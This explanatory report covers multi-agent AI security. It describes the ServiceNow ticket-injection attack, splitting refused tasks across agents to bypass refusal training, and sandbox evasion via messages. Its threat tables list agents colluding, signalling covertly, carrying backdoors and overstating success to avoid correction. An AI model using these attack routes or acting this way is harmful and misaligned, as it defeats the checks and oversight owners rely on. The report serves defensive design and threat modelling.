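# Secure design of multi-agent AI systems: threats that arise from interaction and how to design against them

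## What a multi-agent system is and how single agents are secured

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools and often memory that acts towards a goal. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another because they exchange messages, read and write the same files, hand each other work or vote on an answer. Some companies build such systems to divide up long tasks. Others end up with one because each department automated its own work and the departments have to deal with each other. Even if each agent is secure and passes its own tests, the agents can still do harm as a group.

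ServiceNow, whose platform companies use to handle support tickets, offers AI agents under the name Now Assist. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November on an attack that Aaron Costello, then at the security vendor AppOmni, had worked out against them. Costello set up a test account that could create tickets but could not read anyone else's. From it he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that might read it. An administrator's request then set an agent that sorts and summarises tickets to work on this one, and the agent treated the description as part of its job. It had no tool for editing records. The platform, however, lets agents recruit each other, and it found an agent that manages records. That second agent read a ticket closed to the test account and copied the contents into the attacker's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against hidden instructions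 was on throughout, and by AppOmni's account ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended. (AppOmni sells a product that watches for such behaviour.)

The summarising agent could not have done this damage alone. The records agent performed a routine task for another agent, within the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation. A single agent with both sets of tools could have been tricked in the same way, so the number of agents does not fully explain the failure. But the interaction between the two agents undid a separation of duties that a company might have relied on.

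Some threats to a multi-agent system come from interaction between agents, while others would affect a single agent too. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can easily mistake a failure that merely occurs in a multi-agent system for one that depends on interaction. They say interaction may leave an existing weakness unchanged, make it worse, create a new failure when agents are combined, or put at risk something that exists only between agents, such as the independence of votes. In one example, agents that are safe individually fail together because their truthful reports steer the group towards a false conclusion.

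This can also happen without an attacker. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of a report it commissioned, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that had never existed. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The others treated the file as evidence of a real list that had become corrupted, and the whole group began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover.

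### Agents, owners and delegation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind that summary, describes an agent as a model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text, and the loop repeats. A program that calls a model once, or in a fixed sequence, is not an agent in this sense.

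A tool is anything the software lets the model operate, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Memory is any information that carries over from earlier steps to later ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes the active conversation from stores that last for one session and stores that persist across sessions. If an attacker plants something in a persistent store, an agent may read it weeks later during an unrelated task.

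The owner is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Authority is what the owner permits the agent to do, including which tools, credentials and budget it may use and whether it may pass work on. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and assigns them. When a company hires someone, for example, an orchestrator might assign personnel records to one agent, opening computer accounts to another and setting up payroll to a third. Each of these three agents is a specialist, with one kind of subtask and the tools for it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the same three departments in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* to explain why firms would want their agents to communicate directly.

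Delegation means handing another agent a task together with some authority to carry it out. Giving the accounts agent permission to open a mailbox in a new employee's name is delegation, whereas telling the payroll agent that the employee starts on Monday is only a message. Some agents can also create further agents while they work, so there may be no complete list of participants beforehand. In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise generally giving a new agent a subset of its creator's permissions.

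Yang and colleagues count each participant that others can address separately as one agent, regardless of the number of models. Two agents that run on the same model therefore count as two, while a planner, a critic and a verifier that all work inside one agent count as one. Agents can be connected by any channel through which one affects another, such as a shared document. Two employees' assistants that edit the same calendar therefore form a multi-agent system that nobody designed. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that they generally had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The two main exceptions were accidental connections like the shared calendar and coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel.

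### Who can reach whom, and who is in charge

Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, work with three basic forms:

- In a star, an orchestrator in the middle relays all communication, and the specialists never write to each other directly.
- In a chain, the agents run in a fixed order and each receives the output of the one before.
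- In a mesh, agents write to each other as peers, and none of them controls the rest.

With *n* agents, a star or a chain has *n* − 1 links and a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten agents need nine links in a star or chain and 45 in a mesh. A star has one natural place for checks, the central agent, but an attacker who controls that agent could reach all the others. A mesh has no natural place for checks. In a chain, each agent may shorten or filter what it receives, so the purpose of the task can be lost before the last agent acts.

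If every specialist in a star can read and write the same shared memory file, any two of them can exchange information without going through the orchestrator. A diagram that includes only messages does not show these paths.

A system's ownership matters as much as its shape. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can set all the instructions and permissions, read all the logs and shut everything down. In a network of agents with different owners, each owner controls only its own agents, and the owners may want different things. A contract or a platform's rules may bind the others, but on the open internet possibly nothing does. Reid and colleagues caution that a system with one owner can become part of a network with several, as a help desk built for human customers does as soon as one customer sends an agent to ask the questions.

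### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text where an agent will read it, for example in a web page or an email. Costello's ticket worked this way, as might a line that a job applicant hides in a CV to make the recruiter's model approve it.

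Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give marked instructions more weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection.

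He proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The designer should then ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and limit that. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. By default, Now Assist broke this rule, because an agent that read a low-ranking user's ticket kept the administrator's rights, and so did the agent it recruited.

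Developers also try to make agents prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Chu gives the typical ranking as developer, operator, user and, last, the environment, which includes everything tools return. A message from another agent has no settled rank. It may carry the user's wishes or repeat a sentence from a stranger's web page, and the receiving agent gets text in both cases.

### What the usual protections assume

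Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it works only if the model sees enough of the request to recognise the harm. Chu notes that models learn this behaviour from single exchanges of a request and a reply. An orchestrator breaks a request into pieces, which can hide the harm. Hagag and colleagues give the example of a harmful browser task that a single agent refuses. When an orchestrator on the same model divides the task among specialists for navigating, typing, scrolling and clicking, each specialist carries out its step without receiving the full request, which its training would have led it to refuse.

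Filters inspect text entering or leaving a model and block what looks dangerous. They suit a chatbot, which takes one input and gives one output. This approach relies on text crossing a single boundary and on dangerous content looking dangerous when it crosses. Even a single agent has more inputs to check, since it also reads tool results and memories. In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a fragment that is harmless when filtered may become dangerous when combined with another later. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system. This is sound advice, but adding filters does not help against a phrasing that none of them recognises.

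Ordinary software enforces tool permissions, regardless of what the model has read. The principle of least privilege says that an agent should have only the access its task requires, and an allow list names the tools it may use. These controls rely on an agent being able to cause only what its own permissions cover, which is no longer true once it can ask another agent with broader permissions to act for it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs show these as the actions of a trusted agent.

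A sandbox confines an agent to an environment from which it cannot reach other systems. This assumes that harm leaves through channels the sandbox controls, such as network connections or file access. Agents that cooperate must be able to exchange messages, so a sandboxed agent can send an instruction, as legitimate traffic, to an outside agent with more access. A designer can instead put the whole group in one large sandbox, which makes the outside world safer but does not protect the agents inside from each other.

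Human approval means that a person must confirm an action before it happens. It would probably have helped in the ServiceNow case, and AppOmni advises running tools that change records or send email in a supervised mode, where the user reviews each action first. But approval only works if there is one recognisable decision and the reviewer has the time and context to judge it. When a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent each contribute a part, the reviewer may see a reasonable payment request but not how it arose. The number of actions to review also grows with the number of agents.

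### What carries over from distributed systems

Engineers have spent decades securing computers that depend on other computers, and much of that work applies directly to multi-agent systems. It includes least privilege, cryptographic methods for proving one machine's identity to another, and "zero trust", the principle that a request should not be trusted just because it comes from inside the network. Work on Byzantine fault tolerance, which goes back to 1982, shows how a group of computers can reach agreement even if some send false or contradictory messages. In the classic case, this works as long as fewer than a third are faulty. The guarantee is hard to apply to agents that share a model, because one misleading text may fool all of them at once. It is also hard to apply to systems where agents create new agents, because the total keeps changing.

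The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber-security frameworks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues for a new field because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The Directorate has the better case on identity and access control, since the existing tools work and many deployments neglect them. The case for a new field rests mostly on the risks from messages agents send each other.

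A conventional payment service accepts a few types of message and rejects all others, and a valid message can trigger only the operations its programmers listed. An agent that accepts free text has no such list, so any sentence may change what it does next, within the limits of its tools. A signature therefore gives less assurance than it does in a conventional service. It can prove that a request came from the summarising agent, but not that the request began with the administrator rather than in a stranger's ticket. To establish that, the system needs provenance, a record of where content came from and what has happened to it since. Yang and colleagues point out that even when each exchange is valid on its own, a summary or hand-off can lose the origin, purpose or authority on which a later decision depends.

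Designers can recover some of the old discipline by making agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing prose. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel request that omits the departure airport. A booking agent reading free text assumes the trip starts from the head office and buys the wrong ticket, whereas an empty departure field prompts it to ask. Fixed fields reduce flexibility, however, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential to the range of tasks that agents can take on. Most real forms also keep at least one open text box, such as the description field of a support ticket, which can carry an injected instruction as easily as any other free text.

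## What existing security frameworks cover and leave out

Security frameworks usually list threats or protective measures for the designer to check against each part of a system. A designer who checked ServiceNow's agents one by one this way would have missed what the summarising agent could get the records agent to do.

Treating the whole group as one large agent with all the tools is not enough either, because it hides the hand-offs and anything else that exists only between agents, such as the independence of votes. It would have exposed the ServiceNow weakness, though, since an agent that reads strangers' tickets and also edits records is an obvious risk.

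### An audit of 16 frameworks

An audit from March 2026 tried to measure how much the frameworks miss. It used generative AI to identify threats from technical descriptions of multi-agent systems, and experts checked the results. This produced a list of 193 threats in nine categories. The audit then scored 16 frameworks on every threat, with 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

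The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The Pentagon's generative AI toolkit and ATFAA/SHIELD, a framework by two authors at Amazon Web Services, followed with 62.2% each. A set of ethical guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit had the lowest coverage, at 6.2%.

"Coverage" here means the share of threats on which a framework scored at least 2. OWASP scored 3 on 28 threats, 2 on 98 and 1 on the remaining 67, so it covered 126 of 193, or 65.3%. These counts give an average score of 1.798, which matches the audit's reported figure.

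The abstract, however, states that no framework covers a majority of any single category. That cannot be true under the same definition of coverage, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover at least 65.3% of the threats in some category. OWASP also averaged 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, which is possible only if at least 11 of them scored 2 or 3. The intended claim may be the one under one of the paper's charts, that in no category do most frameworks give meaningful guidance. Even this is uncertain for memory poisoning, where more than half the scores could be 2 or higher given the average of 1.578.

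A score of 2 is also easy to get. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework describes how agencies should assign responsibility for AI and contains no specific technical controls, yet in the audit it counts as covering 79 threats, or 40.9%. If only direct and specific remedies counted, OWASP's coverage would fall from 65.3% to 14.5%. The 65.3% is therefore the share of threats on which OWASP offers some help.

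The 16 frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.231. Agents can behave differently when given the same input twice, so a test that succeeds once proves little, and an attack that works only occasionally can look like normal variation. The next lowest averages were 1.340 for data leakage and 1.369 for the exploitation of trust between agents, which includes cases where a compromised agent persuades a more privileged one to take a harmful action.

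### What the use of generative AI does to the figures

Every percentage in the audit depends on what the list contains, and generative AI makes it easy to produce a long list. Many entries describe an ordinary computing problem and add that it would affect several agents at once. In one, all of a company's agents automatically download whichever software package is labeled "latest", so an attacker who replaces the package reaches every agent, just as they would reach every server in an ordinary group that did the same.

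How the threats are divided up also matters. The three categories with the worst coverage are also the three longest, with 34 entries each, and together they make up more than half the list. Some entries are very narrow, such as data leaking from one particular planning algorithm. Another is a catch-all for "other" ways to exploit trust, which any framework would probably struggle to cover. It is one of the five threats on which every framework got the minimum score.

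Expert checking should have removed impossible threats, but it does not show which of the rest are common or serious. The paper describes its entries as plausible attacks, which need not correspond to confirmed weaknesses in any product. Some scenarios contain precise numbers that are not measurements. In one, four agents each handle part of a mortgage application and keep separate logs, and an investigator needs 4.5 hours instead of half an hour to reconstruct the decision.

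Still, the mortgage scenario and others describe real design problems. In one of the others, a retrieval agent fetches a legal document with a record of its source, a summarising agent drops the source, and a third agent makes a decision that nobody can trace back. The list is useful as a set of questions to ask about a design. The ranking of frameworks is less useful than it looks, because OWASP leads the next two by six threats out of 193, and a slightly different reading of "moderate" could reverse the order.

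### OWASP's multi-agent guide and its proposed extension

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies the organisation's existing list of agent threats to systems in which several agents work together. It uses a method called MAESTRO. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* describes MAESTRO as a seven-layer approach designed for agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. For example, a compromised database might change what an agent decides several layers up.

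Analyzing a system by layer is a good way to find such paths, but two agents in the same layer can still harm each other. In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 more classes of threat in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judged that the OWASP guide partly covered seven of these and did not cover the other ten.

Their proposal applies the research agenda that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set out earlier that year. The agenda calls for defences against any threat that is mathematically or physically possible, without waiting for incidents. This approach makes sense for failures that existing logs would not reveal, such as agents that coordinate secretly, but it gives a designer with a limited budget no way to decide what to deal with first. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt illustrate each class with a short scenario but do not estimate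 how often any of the classes occurs.

**Unsafe delegation escalation** occurs when an agent gains unintended authority because permissions pass along with delegated work. In one example, a verifier, whose job is to check other agents' output, inherits permissions and starts carrying out tasks itself. An administrator can see when a single agent has too many permissions by looking at its settings. In this case, the extra permissions come from the way the agents are connected, so a review of each agent's original settings may miss them.

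**Goal drift in delegated chains** can occur without an attacker or an obvious mistake. For example, one agent plans a task, another adjusts the plan, and a third completes an action that no longer serves the original goal. A single agent can also lose track of its goal over a long task, but it may still have the original request to refer to, whereas the last agent in a chain may have only the previous agent's version. To find out how much the chain contributes to drift, a designer could give one agent the same task with the same number of steps and compare the results.

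**Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits** combine agents that have different abilities or restrictions. An attacker might get code from a model that refuses harmful requests, and unsafe wording from a model whose refusals someone has disabled. The combined output is dangerous, although neither model's checks detect it. The agents need not be connected, since the attacker can copy text from one to the other. The first model's owner then sees only innocent requests, and better design of that owner's system can do little about the part of the attack that happens elsewhere.

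**Context distortion** is the damage a defence causes when it alters the information passing through it. For example, a filter might remove an important detail from a database query, causing the database to return wrong or sensitive information. This can happen with a single agent, but it is worse when every message between several agents is filtered, because small losses can add up. Rewording messages to disrupt secret signals between agents, a defence that only multi-agent systems would need, carries the same risk. Designers who add filters between agents should therefore measure how much the filters harm legitimate work.

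The other 13 classes vary just as widely in how much they depend on there being several agents. The last column below shows whether one agent working alone could fail in the same way.

| Proposed class | Example from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | Could one agent alone fail this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Metric overfitting | Outputs contain the keywords that an evaluation script looks for | Yes |
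| Evaluation framework failures | Vague success criteria let invented answers pass | Yes |
| AI supply chain social engineering | AI-generated messages manipulate the people who maintain open-source software | Yes, the targets are people |
| Reasoning collapse | A planner passes on vague subgoals and an executor tries invalid actions | Yes, but a hand-off can remove context that would have helped |
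| Hallucinated inference | An executor invents a function and a verifier accepts it out of trust | In part: one agent can invent it, but the approval makes it look checked |
| Affective prompt framing | An executor's confident tone sways a verifier | In part: a user's tone can sway a single agent |
| Trust misuse | An executor overstates its success to avoid having its work undone | In part: an agent can mislead its user |
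| Context confusion | A verifier mixes up messages from agents with different roles | In part: an agent can mix up emails from different people |
| Delegation pressure | A planner forces a task through despite a verifier's objections | No |
| Emergent collusion | A verifier accepts everything to keep success rates high | No |
| Emergent covert coordination | A planner and a verifier develop a private signal that a filter misses | No |
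| Multi-agent backdoors | A hidden feature of a model lets its copies signal to each other | No |
| Emergent insider threats | Agents with conflicting objectives attack the verifier | No |

Metric overfitting is worth fixing wherever it appears, but calling it a multi-agent threat could lead a designer to change how the agents are connected when the fault is in the evaluation script. The classes marked "No" are the most useful additions to a single-agent checklist. In several of them, a verifier still issues approvals but is no longer an independent check.

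### What later documents have added

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) launched in December, closes some of these gaps. It ranks broad categories of risk and illustrates them with incidents, so it usefully complements the research agenda's speculative approach. The entries most relevant to connections between agents are identity and privilege abuse, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures.

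Unsafe delegation escalation now fits clearly under identity and privilege abuse, which Microsoft, in its summary of the list, defines as the exploitation of delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles. The ServiceNow attack also belongs in this category. It fits less well under insecure communication, which Microsoft describes as faking, intercepting or altering messages where authentication or integrity checks are weak, because the message between the two ServiceNow agents was genuine.

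OWASP's entries only partly cover goal drift. The entry on cascading failures concerns a single fault that spreads, and SC Media reports that OWASP lists rapid propagation among the symptoms. This fits an invented fact that one agent passes to the next, but it fits drift less well because drift can build up from many small changes, none of which looks like a fault. The entry on rogue agents includes agents that pursue the wrong goal, such as an agent that deletes backups to cut costs, so it covers some cases of metric overfitting.

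None of the ten headings mentions attacks that combine individually safe agents or damage caused by defensive filters. One entry is about agents that persuade people to approve harmful actions, but its heading does not cover agents that persuade each other.

*MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It finds OWASP's Top 10 too general for engineers who work on that protocol. Its example is a "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after someone has come to rely on it. This threat falls under several of the Top 10's headings but matches none of them precisely. The criticism is fair if the Top 10 is treated as an engineering specification, but a list of ten items is unlikely to be detailed enough for that purpose.

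The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between single-agent and multi-agent systems but has not yet published guidance that reflects the difference. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. ("Super Intelligence" has been the US government's official term for all AI since a September 2026 executive order.) NIST released the concept paper in August 2025. As of early December 2026, both agent overlays were still proposals, and the only detailed text available was an outline for predictive AI, from January.

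A second document, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is further along. It is a taxonomy of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them. NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition, Special Publication 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. It is open for public comment until 18 December 2026, so its terms may still change.

The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. This is a sensible way to organise attacks, but it leaves no obvious place for failures without an attacker, such as goal drift or the search for the nonexistent contact list. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, does cover agents that overstep their limits on their own. NIST is also developing principles for agent identity,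 set out in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

### What to take from each framework

OWASP's Top 10 is the best starting point for most designers because it is short and names the main ways one agent can harm another. OWASP's documents also scored highest on the design phase in the March 2026 audit, with an average of 2.054. Designers should apply each entry to every connection as well as every agent. For identity and privilege abuse, they should consider what each agent can get done through the others as well as what its own permissions allow. They must also add to the list failures that happen without an attacker and damage caused by the defences themselves.

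The MAESTRO method takes more work and suits a team that can diagram its whole system and review it layer by layer. *MAESTRO*, a playbook based on OWASP's guide, presents the method as a complement to OWASP's list of threats, so a team would use both. The team should also add the threat classes from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt that can arise only with more than one agent. For example, if a planner, an executor and a verifier share a single measure of success, the team should ask whether the verifier gains anything by rejecting bad work.

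MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, helps designers choose which attacks to try against a design. It includes real cases and scored highest in the audit on the exploitation of trust, at 2.09. It gives less guidance on monitoring a running system. The Pentagon's toolkit is more practical for that because it recommends particular testing and monitoring tools, and it scored highest in the audit on development and operation. It is weak on threats specific to multi-agent systems, such as instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, so the designer has to write tests for these.

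Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failures in agentic systems is useful for examining threats to memory. It describes how an attacker can plant an instruction in an assistant's long-term memory so that the assistant adds a hidden recipient to every email. If several agents share the memory, the designer needs to work out what each agent could do with a planted instruction, because an agent that can't send email may still be able to make payments.

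An organisation that already follows SP 800-53 can keep its controls for access, logging and system boundaries, but it will have to adapt them itself until NIST publishes the multi-agent overlay. For example, it may satisfy a logging control by having every agent record its own actions. To reconstruct the mortgage decision, it would also need logs that include a shared case number and record which agent's output led to which later step. If all the agents use the same database password, the database's log cannot show which of them made a change.

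A designer cannot learn from these frameworks which agents in a particular system can affect each other, whose authority they can use, or what information is lost between them, because those facts depend on the deployment. The designer has to establish them before a list of threats is of much use.

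## Mapping the system and finding the threats that come from interaction

A designer can find out which agents affect each other by drawing the system before consulting any list of threats. The designer first lists the agents and their owners, then draws who can message whom, marks shared state and authority, states what the system must protect, decides where an attacker might start, and traces each route from there to a harm. The designer could then use OWASP's multi-agent guide to look for gaps in the map.

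### Agents, links and shared state

Suppose a company has five agents that process the invoices its suppliers send by email:

- The mail reader opens emails and attachments and reports the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the bank account. It has no other tools.
- The orchestrator receives these reports, splits the work into tasks and assigns them.
- The records agent reads and edits the supplier register, which holds each supplier's orders and bank account.
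- The reviewer compares an invoice with the register and approves or rejects it. It cannot edit the register.
- The payments agent pays approved invoices of up to €10,000 into the account listed in the register.

The company owns all five. If a supplier's agent sent the invoices and answered questions about them, the map would need a second owner.

The agents form a star around the orchestrator, but the records agent writes to the register, which the reviewer and the payments agent both read, so information can reach them without passing through the orchestrator. If a diagram showed only messages, the reviewer would look independent of the records agent.

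Such a drawing also leaves out who can approve an action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes experiments that separated routing, authorisation and execution, and concludes that nobody can judge a system's safety from its topology alone. The map of the invoice system should show that the orchestrator sends the payment task, the reviewer authorises it and the payments agent carries it out. It should also show that the mail reader may be able to get the register changed, since the orchestrator can pass the mail reader's requests to the records agent.

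A person can draw the connections between five agents by hand, but software can map connections that form while the system runs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes software that adds a link to a graph for every message and tool call. In one example, a hostile text message leads the agent that reads messages to ask a settings agent to uninstall an app, and the graph gains a link between the two agents. But the graph resets after each round, so it would not connect a register entry that an agent changed in March with a payment in April. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) generated graphs of possible multi-step attacks for two multi-agent applications. This method helps when there are too many routes to trace by hand, though the designer still has to describe the system accurately first.

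### What to protect and where an attacker might start

A security property should be specific enough to test. One example is that the company pays only for goods it ordered, and only into an account that an employee has confirmed with the supplier by phone, whereas "payments must be secure" is too vague. Yang and colleagues count a change in accuracy or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property, so a reviewer that becomes slower or more abrupt has not failed in that sense.

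Their September 2026 review distinguishes four starting positions for an attacker. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, like a fraudster who emails an invoice. A user-level attacker works through a legitimate interface, as a dishonest finance employee could. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something all the agents depend on, such as the register, the orchestrator or the logs. Attackers in the same position can have different powers. One who controls the mail reader can lie about invoices, while one who controls the payments agent may be able to send money directly. The designer should therefore note what each attacker can read and change.

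From the starting position, the attacker's influence passes through one or more of six interaction points:

- Admission, where an email, a user or a new agent enters the system.
- Message transfer, where one agent's output reaches another.
- State propagation, where an agent stores something that affects others later, such as an account number in the register.
- Authority transfer, where an agent delegates work or uses a privileged tool.
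- Collective commitment, where several agents' outputs become one decision, such as an approval.
- Detection and intervention, where a person or program checks, blocks or reverses something. Attackers can target these checks too.

The route ends in one or more of seven failures. Harmful influence may spread beyond the agent it first reached, which is a containment failure. Agents that should judge independently may stop doing so, or a group decision may become corrupt. Agents may drift from an authorised goal, private information may reach an agent that should not have it, and an agent may use authority beyond the purpose it was granted for. One part of the system may also use up or block resources that other parts need.

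One failure can lead to another. Yang and colleagues describe a possible chain in which influence spreads, redirects later behaviour, becomes accepted as evidence, gains authority and exposes private information. They assembled the chain from separate papers, and no single study demonstrates all of it.

### Eight recurring attack paths

The review groups attacks into eight recurring paths. The last column below shows how many works the review lists as main evidence for each path. All of these works had passed peer review or had at least ten citations by the review's cutoff date.

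| Path | Usual route | Resulting failure | Example in the invoice system | Main works listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Outside content or a user, through admission, messages and group decisions | Corrupt decision or misuse of authority | An email and its attachment look harmless separately but form a payment request together | 10 |
| Propagation and persistence | Outside content or a member agent, through admission, messages and stored state | Loss of containment | A false account in the register affects later invoices | 11 |
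| Routing and role manipulation | A member agent or infrastructure, through admission, messages and group decisions | Loss of containment, corrupt decision or misuse of authority | A compromised router sends large invoices to a more lenient reviewer | 7 |
| Coordination and manipulation | Member agents, through messages and group decisions | Loss of independence or corrupt decision | Compromised reviewers outvote an honest one | 13 |
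| Steering by peers or shared state | A member agent, through messages, stored state and group decisions | Drift from the authorised goal | Repeated notes about urgency lead the reviewer to stop checking orders | Thin: 4 related works |
| Leakage between agents | A user, member agent or infrastructure, through messages, stored state and delegated work | Exposure of private information | A reply to one supplier reveals another's prices | 11 |
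| Delegation and authority | Outside content or a member agent, through messages, stored state and delegated work | Misuse of authority | The mail reader's report leads the records agent to change an account | 10 |
| Shared resources and control | A member agent or infrastructure, through messages, privileged actions and the checks themselves | Loss of service | One agent floods the reviewer, so genuine invoices wait | Thin: 1 work |

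There is little direct evidence of steering, partly because it is hard to demonstrate. Researchers have to specify which goal the agents were supposed to keep and show that interaction moved them away from it. A temporary change of tone or a drop in accuracy is not enough. For shared resources, the one main study is about blocking behaviour that spreads from agent to agent.

A low count does not mean a low risk, because the counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study. The review also warns that an attack that succeeds in the laboratory may not be common in practice. The designer of the invoice system should test what happens when the reviewer receives a thousand invoices at once, since the test is easy to run, even though the literature on this threat is thin. Better-studied paths have gaps too. For example, far more work examines how harmful influence spreads than how to remove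 it afterwards.

Attackers can also combine paths. The designer therefore has to check whether a harm is still reachable by another route after blocking one.

### Four kinds of threat and how to test for them

The map shows how harm could travel, but the designer needs an experiment to learn whether interaction contributes to it. For inherited, amplified and composition-induced threats, the designer removes the relation between the agents and measures whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears. A structurally multi-agent threat affects something that exists only between agents, such as the independence of two votes. Removing the relation would remove the thing under test, so the designer varies the relation instead.

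An **inherited** threat remains when the relation is removed. Suppose a badly formatted invoice makes the mail reader report the wrong total. If this happens just as often when the mail reader works alone, the designer should fix the mail reader and leave the connections as they are.

An **amplified** threat shrinks when the interaction is removed. Zhu (2026) ran the experiment in *SwarmSafe-Delta* on synthetic office tasks, including purchases and payments, with no attacker involved. Three agents produced a recommendation for a fourth, which could check a prerequisite before acting, act at once or do nothing. Zhu kept the recommendation fixed and gave the fourth agent either the real message, a neutral one in the same format or none. The fourth agent broke policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none.

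In a follow-up, all 218 violations came after a message that recommended acting at once. When Claude Sonnet 5 filled every role, the group never produced such a recommendation, and the messages added no violations. Withholding messages to prevent violations would also make the fourth agent less useful. It completed 96.5% of harmless tasks with the real message and 55.9% without it. In 12 further tasks that required information only another agent had, the real message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%.

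Evidence that harm spreads is weaker than a comparison of this kind. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) built a finance system with seven specialist agents, using the older model gpt-4o-mini. Transfers in this system pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks. When they made the risk agent understate the danger, the attack succeeded in 88% of undefended runs. An attack counted as a success if the tampering took place, nothing blocked the run and the system finished with a valid response, even if no money was misdirected. The agents' total deviation from a clean run was about 4.6 times the risk agent's own.

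That ratio cannot fall below one, because the total includes the agent under attack. It also rises when later agents change only the wording of their answers. Rahman and colleagues show that a change to one agent affects the others, but a designer cannot tell from the ratio whether a single agent would have done less damage.

A **composition-induced** threat exists only when the parts are combined. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hid one part of an attack in a user's request and the other in an agent's instructions. They tested the system with neither part, each part alone and both, and counted an attempt as successful if the compromised agent printed a reserved marker. After they optimised the attack, the two parts together succeeded in 60% to 65% of attempts on average, depending on the model.

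Arif and colleagues report almost no activation from either part alone, but their figures include exceptions. With Mistral-7B in one layout, the hidden instructions succeeded in half the attempts on their own and in all of them when both parts were present, so the combination amplified an existing weakness. Designers who use this four-way test should look at each result separately, since an average could hide such a case.

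A **structurally multi-agent** threat needs a different experiment. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer, and each reviewer alone misses 10% of bad invoices. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of bad invoices (0.1 × 0.1). If both miss 8%, the second reviewer adds little protection. The designer can keep both reviewers and vary what they share, for instance by giving one a different model and then a different source of information, to see which change reduces the joint errors.

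*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same method to a different problem. The experiments kept the agents fixed and changed only the links between them. Links that carry a model's internal data instead of text could make the agents comply with more harmful requests, and retraining the links alone reduced this. A single agent can also comply with a harmful request, so the threat doesn't require multiple agents, but the experiments isolate the effect of the links.

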